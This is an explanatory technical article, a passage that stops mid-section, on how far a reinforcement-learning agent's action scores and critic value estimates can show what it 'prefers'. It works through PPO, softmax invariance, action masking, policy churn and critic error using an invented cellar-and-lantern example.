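# Reading a reinforcement-learning agent's preferences from its action scores and value estimates

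## What a trained agent outputs, and three things "preference" can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The agent is now usually a neural network. For each input, a trained network outputs a score for each available action and, in many designs, an estimate of future reward. People who want to know what an agent has learned often start by comparing these numbers with those from an untrained copy of the network. They see which numbers went up and conclude that the agent likes, wants or understands something. How far the numbers support that conclusion depends on what each one measures and how training produced it.

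### States, actions, rewards and returns

At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state $s_t$, and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$ and a new state. The designer of the task decides what earns reward.

In an invented example, an agent moves through a simulated cellar that contains twelve objects, one of them a lantern. It can pick up any object within reach. Leaving by the far door brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else, including the lantern, brings any reward.

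The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps ahead counts as 7.3 now, and the same reward six steps ahead counts as 5.3. Practitioners mostly choose values closer to 1; *Beyond Softmax* (2025), for example, reports training with 0.99. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that discounting effectively drops effects that arrive much later than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps after the action, which is about a hundred steps for 0.99 and ten for 0.9. Value estimates therefore barely reflect rewards well beyond that point.

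### Policy, action score, V, Q and advantage

The policy, or actor, is the part of the agent that maps a state to a probability for each action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Where the actions form a list, the network first computes a raw number $z_a$ for each of them, the action score or logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The higher an action's score is relative to the other scores in that state, the more often the agent takes it. Some policies don't output a list of scores that an analyst could rank. For simulated robots, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses a network that outputs the centre of a bell curve over possible movements.

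The state value is the return to expect from a state if the agent carries on with its current policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

The critic is a network that estimates this quantity, and its output is the critic value, $V(s)$.

The action value is the return to expect if the agent takes one particular action now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

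The advantage is the difference between the two, that is, how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The superscript $\pi$ means that all three quantities depend on the policy, so they can change when the policy changes, even if the world stays the same. Suppose the cellar agent stands beside the lantern. If it takes the lantern, it can see its way and reaches the door three steps later, so the action value is 7.3. If it walks past, it needs six steps in the dark, and the action value is 5.3. Early in training, it takes the lantern one time in four. The state value is then 0.25 × 7.3 + 0.75 × 5.3, or 5.8, and taking the lantern has an advantage of 1.5. Later, the agent takes the lantern nine times in ten. The state value rises to 7.1 and the advantage of taking the lantern falls to 0.2, although the lantern is just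 as useful and the action value of taking it is still 7.3.

The lantern's 7.3 also comes entirely from the door. Something that has never earned any reward can have a high value because reward tends to follow it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts "confusing reward with value" first in its list of practical pitfalls, and people can easily make the same mistake when interpreting an agent as when programming one.

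### One training step of an actor-critic agent

An actor-critic agent has a policy and a critic, and training improves them together over many rounds. The usual example is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular on-policy algorithms, which learn from experience the current policy has just gathered.

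The round begins with acting. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then works out, for each recorded step, whether things went better or worse than the critic had forecast:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the cellar agent picks up the lantern in the early phase, when the critic values the starting state at 5.8. Picking it up earns no reward, and the critic values the new state, with the lantern in hand, at 8.1. The difference is 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 5.8, or about 1.5. This matches the advantage worked out above because this imaginary critic happens to be accurate.

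Real critics are not, so PPO usually looks further ahead than one step. It adds up the differences along the recorded path, with a second factor $\lambda$ that fades out the distant ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is generalized advantage estimation, from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the observed return minus the critic's estimate. This introduces no bias of its own even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because it includes the effects of everything that happened later in the episode. With $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step difference remains, which is much less noisy but inherits the critic's errors. *Beyond Softmax* uses $\lambda = 0.95$, which weights the estimate well towards the observed returns.

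Next comes the critic. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared error between its estimate and a target:

$$L^{VF} = \left(V_{\theta}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2$$

*ULTHO* (2025), a paper on tuning such agents, describes the critic's training target as discounted returns computed with the same advantage estimator. These are commonly called "observed returns", which is slightly inaccurate. When the recording stops before the episode ends, the critic's own estimate for the last state replaces the rewards not yet observed, so the critic learns partly from its own earlier output.

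For the policy, each recorded step proposes a change to the weights $\theta$, and the algorithm averages these proposals over the batch:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \hat{A}_t \cdot \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The advantage estimate multiplies the gradient term, which points towards weights that make the recorded action more probable in the recorded state. An action therefore becomes more probable if it did better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it did worse. Actions the agent did not try get no advantage estimate of their own, but their probabilities still shift because probabilities sum to one and all the actions share most of the network's weights.

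PPO's particular contribution is a brake on this step. Write $\rho_t$ for the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximises

$$L^{CLIP} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops improving once a successful action has become 20 per cent more probable than at the start of the round. The cellar agent's probability of taking the lantern would rise from 0.25 to about 0.30, and raising it further would require fresh experience. After seven rounds at that pace, it would be about 0.9.

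Clipping made a large difference in the 2017 experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven simulated robot tasks, three times per task, and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the agent far worse than the random policy it had started from. *Beyond Softmax* and *ULTHO* both describe the same clipped objective in 2025. When comparing trained and untrained networks, a large change in weights is not evidence of competence, since the failed variant's weights had certainly moved a long way from their starting point.

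Two smaller features of PPO training loosen the tie between an action's score and the reward it brings, so a score increase of 2 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of reward. PPO objectives often include an entropy bonus, a term that favours spread-out probabilities so that the agent keeps exploring. This bonus can keep up the score of an action that has no merit. Implementations such as the one in *Beyond Softmax* also normalise the advantages within each small batch of data, so how much an update changes an action's score depends on what else was in the batch.

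The actor and the critic may share most of their network or none of it. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separate networks learn to extract different information from the same observations, and the actor's and critic's outputs can diverge.

### Which numbers exist in which design

The agent's design determines which of these quantities an analyst can read. A Q-learning agent, such as the deep Q-networks that learned Atari games from pixels, outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for each action. It has no separate policy and takes the action with the largest estimate, apart from some random moves for exploration. Its ranking of actions is therefore a ranking by predicted return.

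PPO trains a policy and a state-value function $V(s)$, but no action-value function $Q$. Its action scores are on a log-probability scale and its critic estimates the value of states, so the network doesn't output the expected return from picking up the lantern. An analyst can approximate that return by taking the action in the simulator and reading the critic's value for the resulting state, but the approximation depends on the critic being right about that state.

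Critic-free methods drop the value estimate. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues lists several quantities that can multiply the gradient term in place of the advantage, the simplest being the total reward of the episode. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, takes a similar approach. An agent trained this way outputs only action scores, so none of its outputs can support the claim that it "expects" more reward after one action than after another.

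So a table of twelve objects ordered by score could show either predicted returns or tendencies to act, and a reader couldn't tell which from the layout.

### Three senses of "the agent prefers X"

Suppose the cellar agent has been trained with PPO. An analyst feeds it a fixed set of states and ranks the twelve pick-up actions by their average score. She repeats this with an untrained baseline, a network with the same architecture but freshly drawn random weights. The lantern stands ninth in the baseline's ranking and second in the trained agent's, a rank change of seven places. She writes that the agent "has learned to value" the lantern.

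Her sentence could mean that the agent tends to choose the lantern. This is preference as choice, and action scores come fairly close to measuring it, because the probabilities in a given state are the agent's tendency to choose each action there. But they hold only for the states she fed in, and an average over many states can hide large differences between them. An object can also rise in the ranking while the agent hardly ever picks it up, if a thirteenth action, such as walking on, takes nearly all the probability.

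Saying that the agent prefers the lantern could mean that it predicts more reward after taking it. This is preference as forecast. A Q-learning agent outputs this prediction directly, as its action values. For this agent, the analyst would have to use the critic, which she has not done, and compare its values for pairs of states that differ only in whether the agent is holding the lantern. Those values estimate the return under the current policy, and she can check them by letting the agent run and adding up the rewards.

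"Preference" could also mean that getting the lantern is a goal that guides the agent's actions, so that it would take a different route if somebody moved the lantern. No output of the network corresponds to this kind of preference. We have to infer what the agent would do across many situations, most of which nobody has tried, or what internal machinery produces its behaviour. The scores are at best one piece of evidence for either inference.

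Even in ordinary cases, an agent can have a preference in one of these senses without having it in all three. The critic can assign a very high value to standing at the threshold of the door, although standing there is not an action the agent chooses from a list. An agent whose goal was the lantern would give a low score to picking it up whenever it was behind a locked grille. In the cellar as described, the agent chooses the lantern and, if its critic is accurate, predicts more reward once it has it, simply because light shortens the way to the door.

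The field's own vocabulary makes it easier to confuse these senses. A standard textbook term for action scores is "action preferences", although textbooks warn that the scores have no interpretation in terms of reward. Textbooks also describe the agent's goal as maximising its return. This defines the task and what the training algorithm works towards, but it does not establish what the finished network is organised around. After training, a PPO policy normally needs only states to run, not a reward signal.

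The analyst has evidence about the agent's choices but none yet about its forecasts. To test whether the lantern is a goal or only a means of reaching the exit, she could put the lantern at one end of a brightly lit cellar and the exit at the other. If the agent goes straight to the exit, it was probably using the lantern as a means. If it goes back for the lantern, it might be pursuing the lantern or repeating a habit that led to reward in the dark, and the original ranking would look the same in either case.

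## What action scores show and what they hide

The analyst ranked the cellar agent's twelve pick-up actions by their average score. These averages are of limited use because an action score has meaning only relative to the other scores in the same state.

### Adding a constant changes nothing

Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities, because a constant $c$ added to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same amount:

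$$\frac{e^{z_a + c}}{\sum_b e^{z_b + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_a}}{e^{c}\sum_b e^{z_b}} = \pi(a \mid s)$$

The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine $c$, which can differ from one state to the next. If the lantern scores 2 in one state and the alternatives score 1 and 0, the agent takes it 67 per cent of the time. If it scores 5 in another state, but the alternatives score 7 and 4, the agent takes it only 11 per cent of the time, despite the higher score.

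The states' constants don't affect her ranking if she averages every action over the same states, because each constant then adds the same amount to all twelve averages. The ranking becomes unreliable if she averages each object only over the states where the agent can reach it, which would be a natural choice. The lantern's average would then include the constants from one part of the cellar, and the rope's average would include those from another. Similarly, a rise of 3.8 in the lantern's score during training doesn't by itself show that the agent's preference for the lantern grew, because all twelve scores may have risen by 3.8.

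Subtracting the mean score in each state removes the constant, and so does working with log-probabilities. For two actions in one state,

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = z_a - z_b$$

A gap of 1 between two action scores always means the agent takes the higher-scoring action about 2.7 times as often as the other. Depending on the training method, the gap may also show how much more reward the agent predicts from that action.

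### When score gaps equal value gaps

In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random as well as the ordinary reward. Entropy measures the randomness, and a setting called the temperature, $\alpha$, fixes how much it counts for. In each state, the best policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

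subject to the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint, gives

$$Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha - \mu = 0$$

The last two terms are the same for every action in the state, so they drop out when we compare two actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(b \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\alpha}$$

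This is the case in which an analyst can read values off a policy. $Q$ differs slightly from the earlier action value because it counts later entropy bonuses as well as later rewards. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive a more general version, in which the agent is penalized for departing from a reference policy. A uniform reference policy gives the formula above. With any other reference policy, the agent's log-probabilities also include the reference policy's log-probabilities, which an analyst has to subtract first.

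Suppose the cellar also holds a candle that sometimes blows out, so taking it is worth 6.7, which is 0.6 less than the lantern's 7.3. If these are the only two actions, an agent trained at $\alpha = 1$ takes the lantern about 65 per cent of the time, and an agent trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ takes it 99.8 per cent of the time. Both agents predict the same advantage for the lantern, but the second looks far more decided because an engineer chose a smaller $\alpha$ before training. Multiplying all the rewards by ten while keeping $\alpha$ fixed has the same effect on the agent's choices as dividing $\alpha$ by ten.

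An analyst who knows $\alpha$ can undo this by multiplying the log-probability difference by $\alpha$, which gives 0.6 in both cases. That is the gap between the agent's estimates, but the estimates can still be wrong. The 2017 paper notes that the values Q-learning methods estimate are, in practice, very inaccurate.

### Why ordinary PPO scores carry no such guarantee

The cellar agent learned by PPO, which contains no term that would hold the score gap at the value gap. The simplest setting in which to see this has one adjustable score for each action in each state, with no neural network. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the slope of expected return with respect to a score in that setting:

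$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in the state, with later visits discounted. If we leave out the factors the lantern and the candle have in common, their scores move apart at a rate of 0.3 when the agent picks each half the time, and about 0.11 when it picks the lantern 90 per cent of the time. The rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the gap grows for as long as training lasts. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) likewise states that, without an added penalty on near-certain choices, a softmax policy reaches the optimum only in the limit, as some scores tend to infinity.

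Given enough training, the agent would choose the better object with near certainty, whether it was worth 0.1 more than its rival or 5 more. The final gap between the action scores depends on how long training ran and how often the agent visited the state, as well as how much better the action was.

PPO's entropy bonus limits the gap between action scores. If the bonus were fixed and training converged, the scores would in principle settle into a relation like the maximum-entropy one, with the bonus weight as the temperature. Normalising the advantages disrupts this relation because the effective temperature becomes the bonus weight times the spread of the advantages in the batch, which changes from batch to batch. Clipping also limits how much the policy changes in each round, and most training runs stop when they reach their training budget, whether or not they have converged. A PPO policy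 that takes the lantern 99 per cent of the time has usually learned that the lantern is better, but the percentage is not a usable measure of how much better.

### The order among rarely chosen actions

The slope formula includes the action's own probability. If two actions have the same advantage, but the agent takes one 30 per cent of the time and the other 0.1 per cent of the time, the first action's score changes 300 times as fast. Once training has pushed an action down to a small probability, its score barely changes. The order in the lower half of a ranking of twelve objects may therefore have little to do with which objects are useful, and can instead reflect which ones started low or fell early.

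Starting values can also affect which actions score highest, at least for a while. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports an experiment with three actions and two starting policies. Both gave the third action a probability of 94 per cent, and they differed only in which of the other two had 5 per cent and which had 1 per cent. From one start, the policy was close to the best one after 100 iterations, but from the other it first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. During that stretch, the wrong action would have had the highest score even though the run was working as designed.

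The policy in that example eventually escaped because each action had its own score. Networks compute all their scores from shared weights, which can make the trap permanent. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) constructs a small case in which increasing one weight raises the score of an inferior action and lowers that of the best one. If the weight starts above 1, training only ever increases it, and the best action's probability stays below a twentieth of the inferior action's no matter how long training continues. A low score can therefore persist for reasons unrelated to reward. The case is a counterexample to a general claim, so it doesn't show how often this happens in large networks.

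Because the network's weights are shared, training can also change the scores of options the agent has never experienced. If the network represents a coil of rope and a length of chain similarly, updates that make the agent more likely to choose the rope tend to raise the chain's score too. The chain would then rise in the ranking as a by-product of the rope's rise. Working out how large a rise could occur by chance requires a comparison with many random networks.

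### What action masking does to ranks

In many tasks, some actions are impossible in some states. The cellar agent, for example, cannot pick up a lantern on the other side of the room. Engineers often handle this by masking, which replaces the scores of impossible actions with a very large negative number before the softmax. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) gives an example with three actions that each have a probability of one third. When a mask rules out the last action, the probabilities become one half, one half and zero.

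Masking also affects learning. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking an action makes the gradient with respect to its score zero. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) concludes that training therefore penalizes valid but disadvantageous actions more than invalid ones. An analyst who reads the scores before the mask is applied can find an invalid action ranked above a valid one that the agent tried and learned to avoid. The invalid action's score in that state comes from the initial weights and from training updates in other states.

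Averaging the scores after the mask is applied ranks objects by how often the agent could reach them, which hides the differences that training produced. For example, if the mask value is minus one million and an object is out of reach in one state out of a hundred, its average score is about minus ten thousand. The sensible procedure is to compare only actions available in the same state, and to count how many states each comparison uses.

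*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a paper on training agents for a strategy game, describes a "naive" variant that uses the mask when choosing actions but computes the update as if there were no mask. Impossible actions then receive gradients, so their scores fall whenever the chosen action did well and rise whenever it did badly. Two agents with identical behaviour could have quite different raw rankings depending on how masking was implemented, and a reader would need the training code to find out why.

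### Policy churn: the top action changes from one update to the next

An agent's action scores usually come from one saved copy of its network, taken from a long training run, and the copy from one update earlier may score a different action highest. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-scoring action changes after a single update in Q-learning agents on fifteen Atari games. These agents keep an older copy of their network to compute training targets. When that copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers compared the two networks' highest-scoring actions on a sample of recorded states.

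One update changed the top action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network, and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. Each DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded steps. Over the ten million updates of a full run, the top action in an average state changes about a million times. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10 per cent of states. The median guess was 1,000, compared with a measured figure of roughly one.

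Much of this change doesn't improve the agent. Late in training, after the game score had stopped changing, each update still switched the top action in about 5 per cent of states. This happened even in Pong, where the agent's play was arguably optimal. For R2D2, the share of states whose top action differed from the starting policy's rose quickly over successive updates, then levelled off at between 20 and 60 per cent in most games. The policy was not much further from its starting point after 100 updates than after 20, which suggests that the top actions in the same subset of states keep switching back and forth.

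Small gaps between action values explain part of this. If the two best actions differ by 0.01, an estimation error of 0.02 is enough to swap them. Schaul and colleagues tested the idea with Advantage Learning, a training method that widens the gaps by lowering the values of inferior actions. Churn fell substantially. They also looked at Catch, a toy game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball, where they could compute the true values exactly. Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, most of the churn was in states where several moves were equally good, typically with the ball high up. In states where only one move would catch the ball, the top action changed less and less often.

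However, near-ties can't fully explain the swaps. When the researchers gave the agent three identical copies of every action, the swaps did not concentrate among the copies, as we would expect if near-ties were the only cause. Freezing every layer except the last, which left only a linear model to train, had the largest effect and reduced churn dramatically. They propose that churn comes from noisy updates combined with a deep network in which each update can affect every state.

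Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, put this second part into a formula. If an update corrects an error $\delta$ at one state and action, the value at some other state $\bar{s}$ and action $\bar{a}$ changes by an amount roughly proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a})^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta$$

The product of the two gradients is large when both estimates depend on the same weights in the same way. This shared dependence lets the agent generalise instead of learning every state separately, but it also causes churn, which is unwanted change in the estimates for other states.

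Churn also occurs outside Q-learning, which matters for the cellar agent. The 2022 paper reported comparable levels in one preliminary experiment with an actor-critic agent. The later study found churn in PPO and in two other actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC, on simulated robots. PPO's clipping does not prevent churn because it applies only to the states in the current batch. Tang and Berseth point out that nothing guarantees that the probabilities stay within the limit for all other states. They then added a penalty on output changes in a separate batch of states. With networks four times the usual width, this raised PPO's average final return on a simulated four-legged robot from about 3,000 to about 4,900, so at least some of the churn was harmful. However, the 2022 experiments suggest that some churn helps Q-learning agents explore. Many of these agents learned well without any deliberate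 random moves, but often collapsed when the researchers also removed the churn.

An analyst can check for churn with little computation by comparing the rankings from several copies of the agent saved near the end of training. If the lantern and the rope swap places from copy to copy, their order doesn't show a preference. A stable ranking is weaker evidence if the engineers reduced the size of the updates to zero towards the end, as many do. In the preliminary actor-critic experiment, churn also fell to zero under such a schedule, so whichever of two nearly tied actions was ahead at that point would have stayed ahead.

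### Turning gaps into "important moments"

Several tools use the gaps within a state to pick out moments worth showing to a person. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, classes them among methods that summarise a policy or explain a sequence of behaviour. The best known is HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It defines the importance of a state as

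$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

According to *From Actions to Words* (2025), the algorithm runs while the agent plays and keeps a short list of the states with the largest $I(s)$, each with a clip of what happened around it. A new state enters the list if its $I(s)$ is higher than the lowest one there. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new state with the most similar one on the list, so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-copies of one scene.

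A high $I(s)$ supports the claim that, by the agent's own estimates, one available action would lose it a lot of reward, though the agent may never have been likely to take that action. If the cellar had an open well, and taking the lantern were worth 7.3, taking the candle 6.7, and stepping into the well 0, the importance would be 7.3, nearly all of it due to the well. The smallest value is also likely to be the least reliable, because a trained agent rarely steps into wells and has little data on them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead subtracts the second-best value from the best, which gives 0.6 here and comes closer to measuring how much the actual choice matters. This difference is also more exposed to churn, because the two estimates may be almost equal.

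Neither version necessarily finds the moments a person wants explained. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the HIGHLIGHTS formula to a small Pac-Man game in which the task was to eat a pill. The formula rated states as important when Pac-Man was right next to the food, because eating and turning away lead to very different returns there, but a player would hardly need guidance in those states.

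A PPO agent has no $Q$ values, so tools for such agents fall back on probabilities. Work on critical states looks for situations in which a few actions are much better than the rest, and for an agent with only a policy it takes a sharply peaked distribution as the sign of one. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute a whole set of such measures, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Their Confidence is high when the entropy of the policy is low. Their Riskiness is the largest minus the smallest $Q$ where $Q$ exists. For the policy-gradient agent they trained on a StarCraft II combat task, they used the gap between the two highest probabilities instead:

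$$\text{Riskiness} = 2\,(p_1 - p_2) - 1$$

The lantern and candle example shows how much the substitute can differ from the original. The value gap is 0.6 in both of the maximum-entropy agents above, but the one trained at $\alpha = 1$ gets a Riskiness of about −0.4 and a Confidence of about −0.9, while the one trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ gets 0.99 and 0.95. These measures can support a claim about how consistently the agent will act in a state, and they can help find states where its choices vary and it might need more training. They can't show that a wrong choice would lose the agent much reward. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that the probability version of Riskiness usually comes out close to Confidence. They tested the measures computationally, without a user study, though in an earlier user study some measures had conveyed an agent's abilities and limits better than others.

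Even a real gap in $Q$ may have little visible effect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) aimed to show people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a chosen moment. Choosing moments by differences in $Q$ didn't work, because the agents returned straight to their original path after one different action and the two clips were almost identical. This is consistent with the definition of $Q$, which covers a single action followed by the agent's normal policy. For the main study, the researchers instead chose moments with a method based on the value of the last state.

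## What a critic's value measures

Besides action scores, the cellar agent outputs a critic value, $V(s)$, which forecasts return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent. The value depends on how large the rewards are, how far off they are, how well the agent plays and how inaccurate the critic is. An analyst can't tell from the number alone how much each of these contributed.

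### Bread and cake

Suppose a different agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, starts each episode in one of two rooms. One room has bread within reach, which pays 1 immediately. The other has a cake on the far side, which pays 2 two steps later. For an agent that always reaches the cake, the true values of the two starting states are

$$V(\text{bread room}) = 1, \qquad V(\text{cake room}) = 0.9^2 \times 2 = 1.62$$

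A clumsier agent reaches the cake half the time and otherwise gets nothing. Its cake room is worth 0.5 × 1.62, or 0.81, and its bread room is still worth 1. An accurate critic for this agent therefore gives the bread room a higher value than the cake room, even though the reward for cake is still twice the reward for bread.

Here, "this agent prefers bread" would be true only of the forecast. If the agent's success rate rose above about 62 per cent, the cake's value would exceed the bread's, even with the same rewards for both foods. Distance can also change the order. When the cake is seven steps away, even the agent that never misses has a cake value of 0.96, just below the bread's. If the engineer had set the discount factor to 0.99, the cake's value would have stayed higher until the cake was 69 steps away.

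The clumsy agent's ranking can also sustain itself. If the agent could choose between the rooms, it would currently get more reward from the bread, so training would push it toward the bread room. It would then go for the cake less often and have fewer chances to get better at reaching it.

A reading of 0.81 is just as hard to interpret on its own. An accurate critic would output it for the clumsy agent, or for a perfect agent if the cake's reward were only 1. A critic that outputs half the true value would also give 0.81 for a perfect agent if the reward were 2. The analyst can distinguish these cases by starting the agent in the cake room many times and recording how often it reaches the cake, how long it takes and how much reward it receives.

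### Learning from its own estimates

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the simplest form of critic training. After each step, the critic's estimate for the current state changes by $\alpha_c\,\delta_t$, where $\alpha_c$ is the step size and $\delta_t$ is the same one-step difference that PPO uses, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Using one estimate as part of the target for another is called bootstrapping. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the step size is 1 and the agent walks to the cake. The first trip changes only the value of the state beside the cake, to 2. The second trip raises the state before it to 1.8, but the critic still values the cake room at 0 until the third trip raises the starting state to 1.62. PPO's targets cover more steps, so the reward affects the estimates for earlier states sooner.

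Bootstrapping also makes a critic's errors hard to detect by checking its values against each other. Suppose a corridor of a hundred steps has a cake at the end, and a critic outputs exactly double the true value everywhere. Each value is still 0.9 times the next one, so $\delta_t$ is zero at every step except the last. This discrepancy, called the Bellman error, is therefore small when averaged over the corridor, even though every value is wrong by 100 per cent. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) argues that the Bellman error is a poor replacement for the error in the values.

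### How far critics are from the true values

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how well critics fit their training targets and the true value function. They trained agents on simulated robot tasks with PPO and its predecessor, TRPO, gathering 2,048 steps of experience per round, and tested the critics on states and actions held out from training. The critics' average relative error was small against the training targets but about 50 per cent against the true value function.

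Both errors were small on the critics' training data, so the large error appeared only with new data. The low error on held-out targets is limited evidence that the critics are accurate, because each target is the previous critic's estimate plus an advantage estimate. A critic that has changed little since the last round will probably match these targets fairly well, even if the targets are wrong.

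We can't tell from an average error of 50 per cent whether a ranking is wrong. If the critic halved every value, it would put bread at 0.5 and cake at 0.81, which is the right order. If it halved only the cake's value, the order would be reversed. The analyst therefore has to check the particular comparison she cares about.

The inaccurate critics were still useful for training. Ilyas and colleagues compared them with a near-true value function, fitted to five million state-action pairs, and with no critic. The trained critics made policy updates only modestly less noisy than using no critic, and the near-true function made them much less noisy than the trained critics did. Yet agents trained with a critic earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one. An agent's good performance is therefore weak evidence that its critic's value estimates are accurate.

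Later work suggests that some of this error is avoidable. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, periodically copied the critic, added small or large random changes to the copies' weights, and kept the copy with the lowest error on recorded experience. Across five robot tasks, with 25 runs per method, agents trained this way earned higher returns. If random changes can lower the critic's error, ordinary training had not reduced it as far as the data allowed. However, they acknowledge that lower error on the batch used for the comparison does not guarantee better predictions on other data.

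*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how much work it takes to check a critic carefully. To estimate true values, the researchers froze the policy, sampled 256 state-action pairs and ran the agent 2,048 times from each. Averaging that many returns reduces random scatter by a factor of about 45 compared with a single return. They then trained new critics from 32 random starts and tracked the error during training. Critics that also trained on experience generated by a learned model of the environment had significantly lower errors, especially early in training. The size of a critic's error therefore depends on the task, the critic's training data and the point in training at which the analyst reads its values.

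In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues report a critic error that matters particularly for comparing objects. They used FrozenLake, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the true value of each square is the probability of reaching the goal from there. When they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's values became smoother from square to square and agreed less well with the true ones. They call this value flattening, and also found it in critics for language models.

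Part of their explanation is a piece of algebra. Suppose the only reward comes at the end, and training uses the final outcome $R$ as the target for every state along the way. If $v_t$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average over the episode's $T$ steps, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalises any variation within the episode. Suppose an episode succeeds, with $R = 1$, and the true chances of success at three points were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A critic that outputs those numbers has an error of 0.31 on this episode, while one that outputs 0.5 each time has a lower error, 0.25.

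Over enough episodes, the correct values still give the lowest error, because squares with a poor chance of success appear mostly in failed episodes. The penalty therefore can't flatten a critic that has unlimited data and flexibility. Li and colleagues measured a second factor in language models: neighbouring states produce similar updates, so training tends to move their values together. If an analyst finds almost the same value with and without the lantern, the critic may be flat, and the lantern may matter more than the difference between the two values indicates.

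### Values that are too high or deliberately low

Q-learning has its own source of error, because its targets use the highest estimate available in the next state:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

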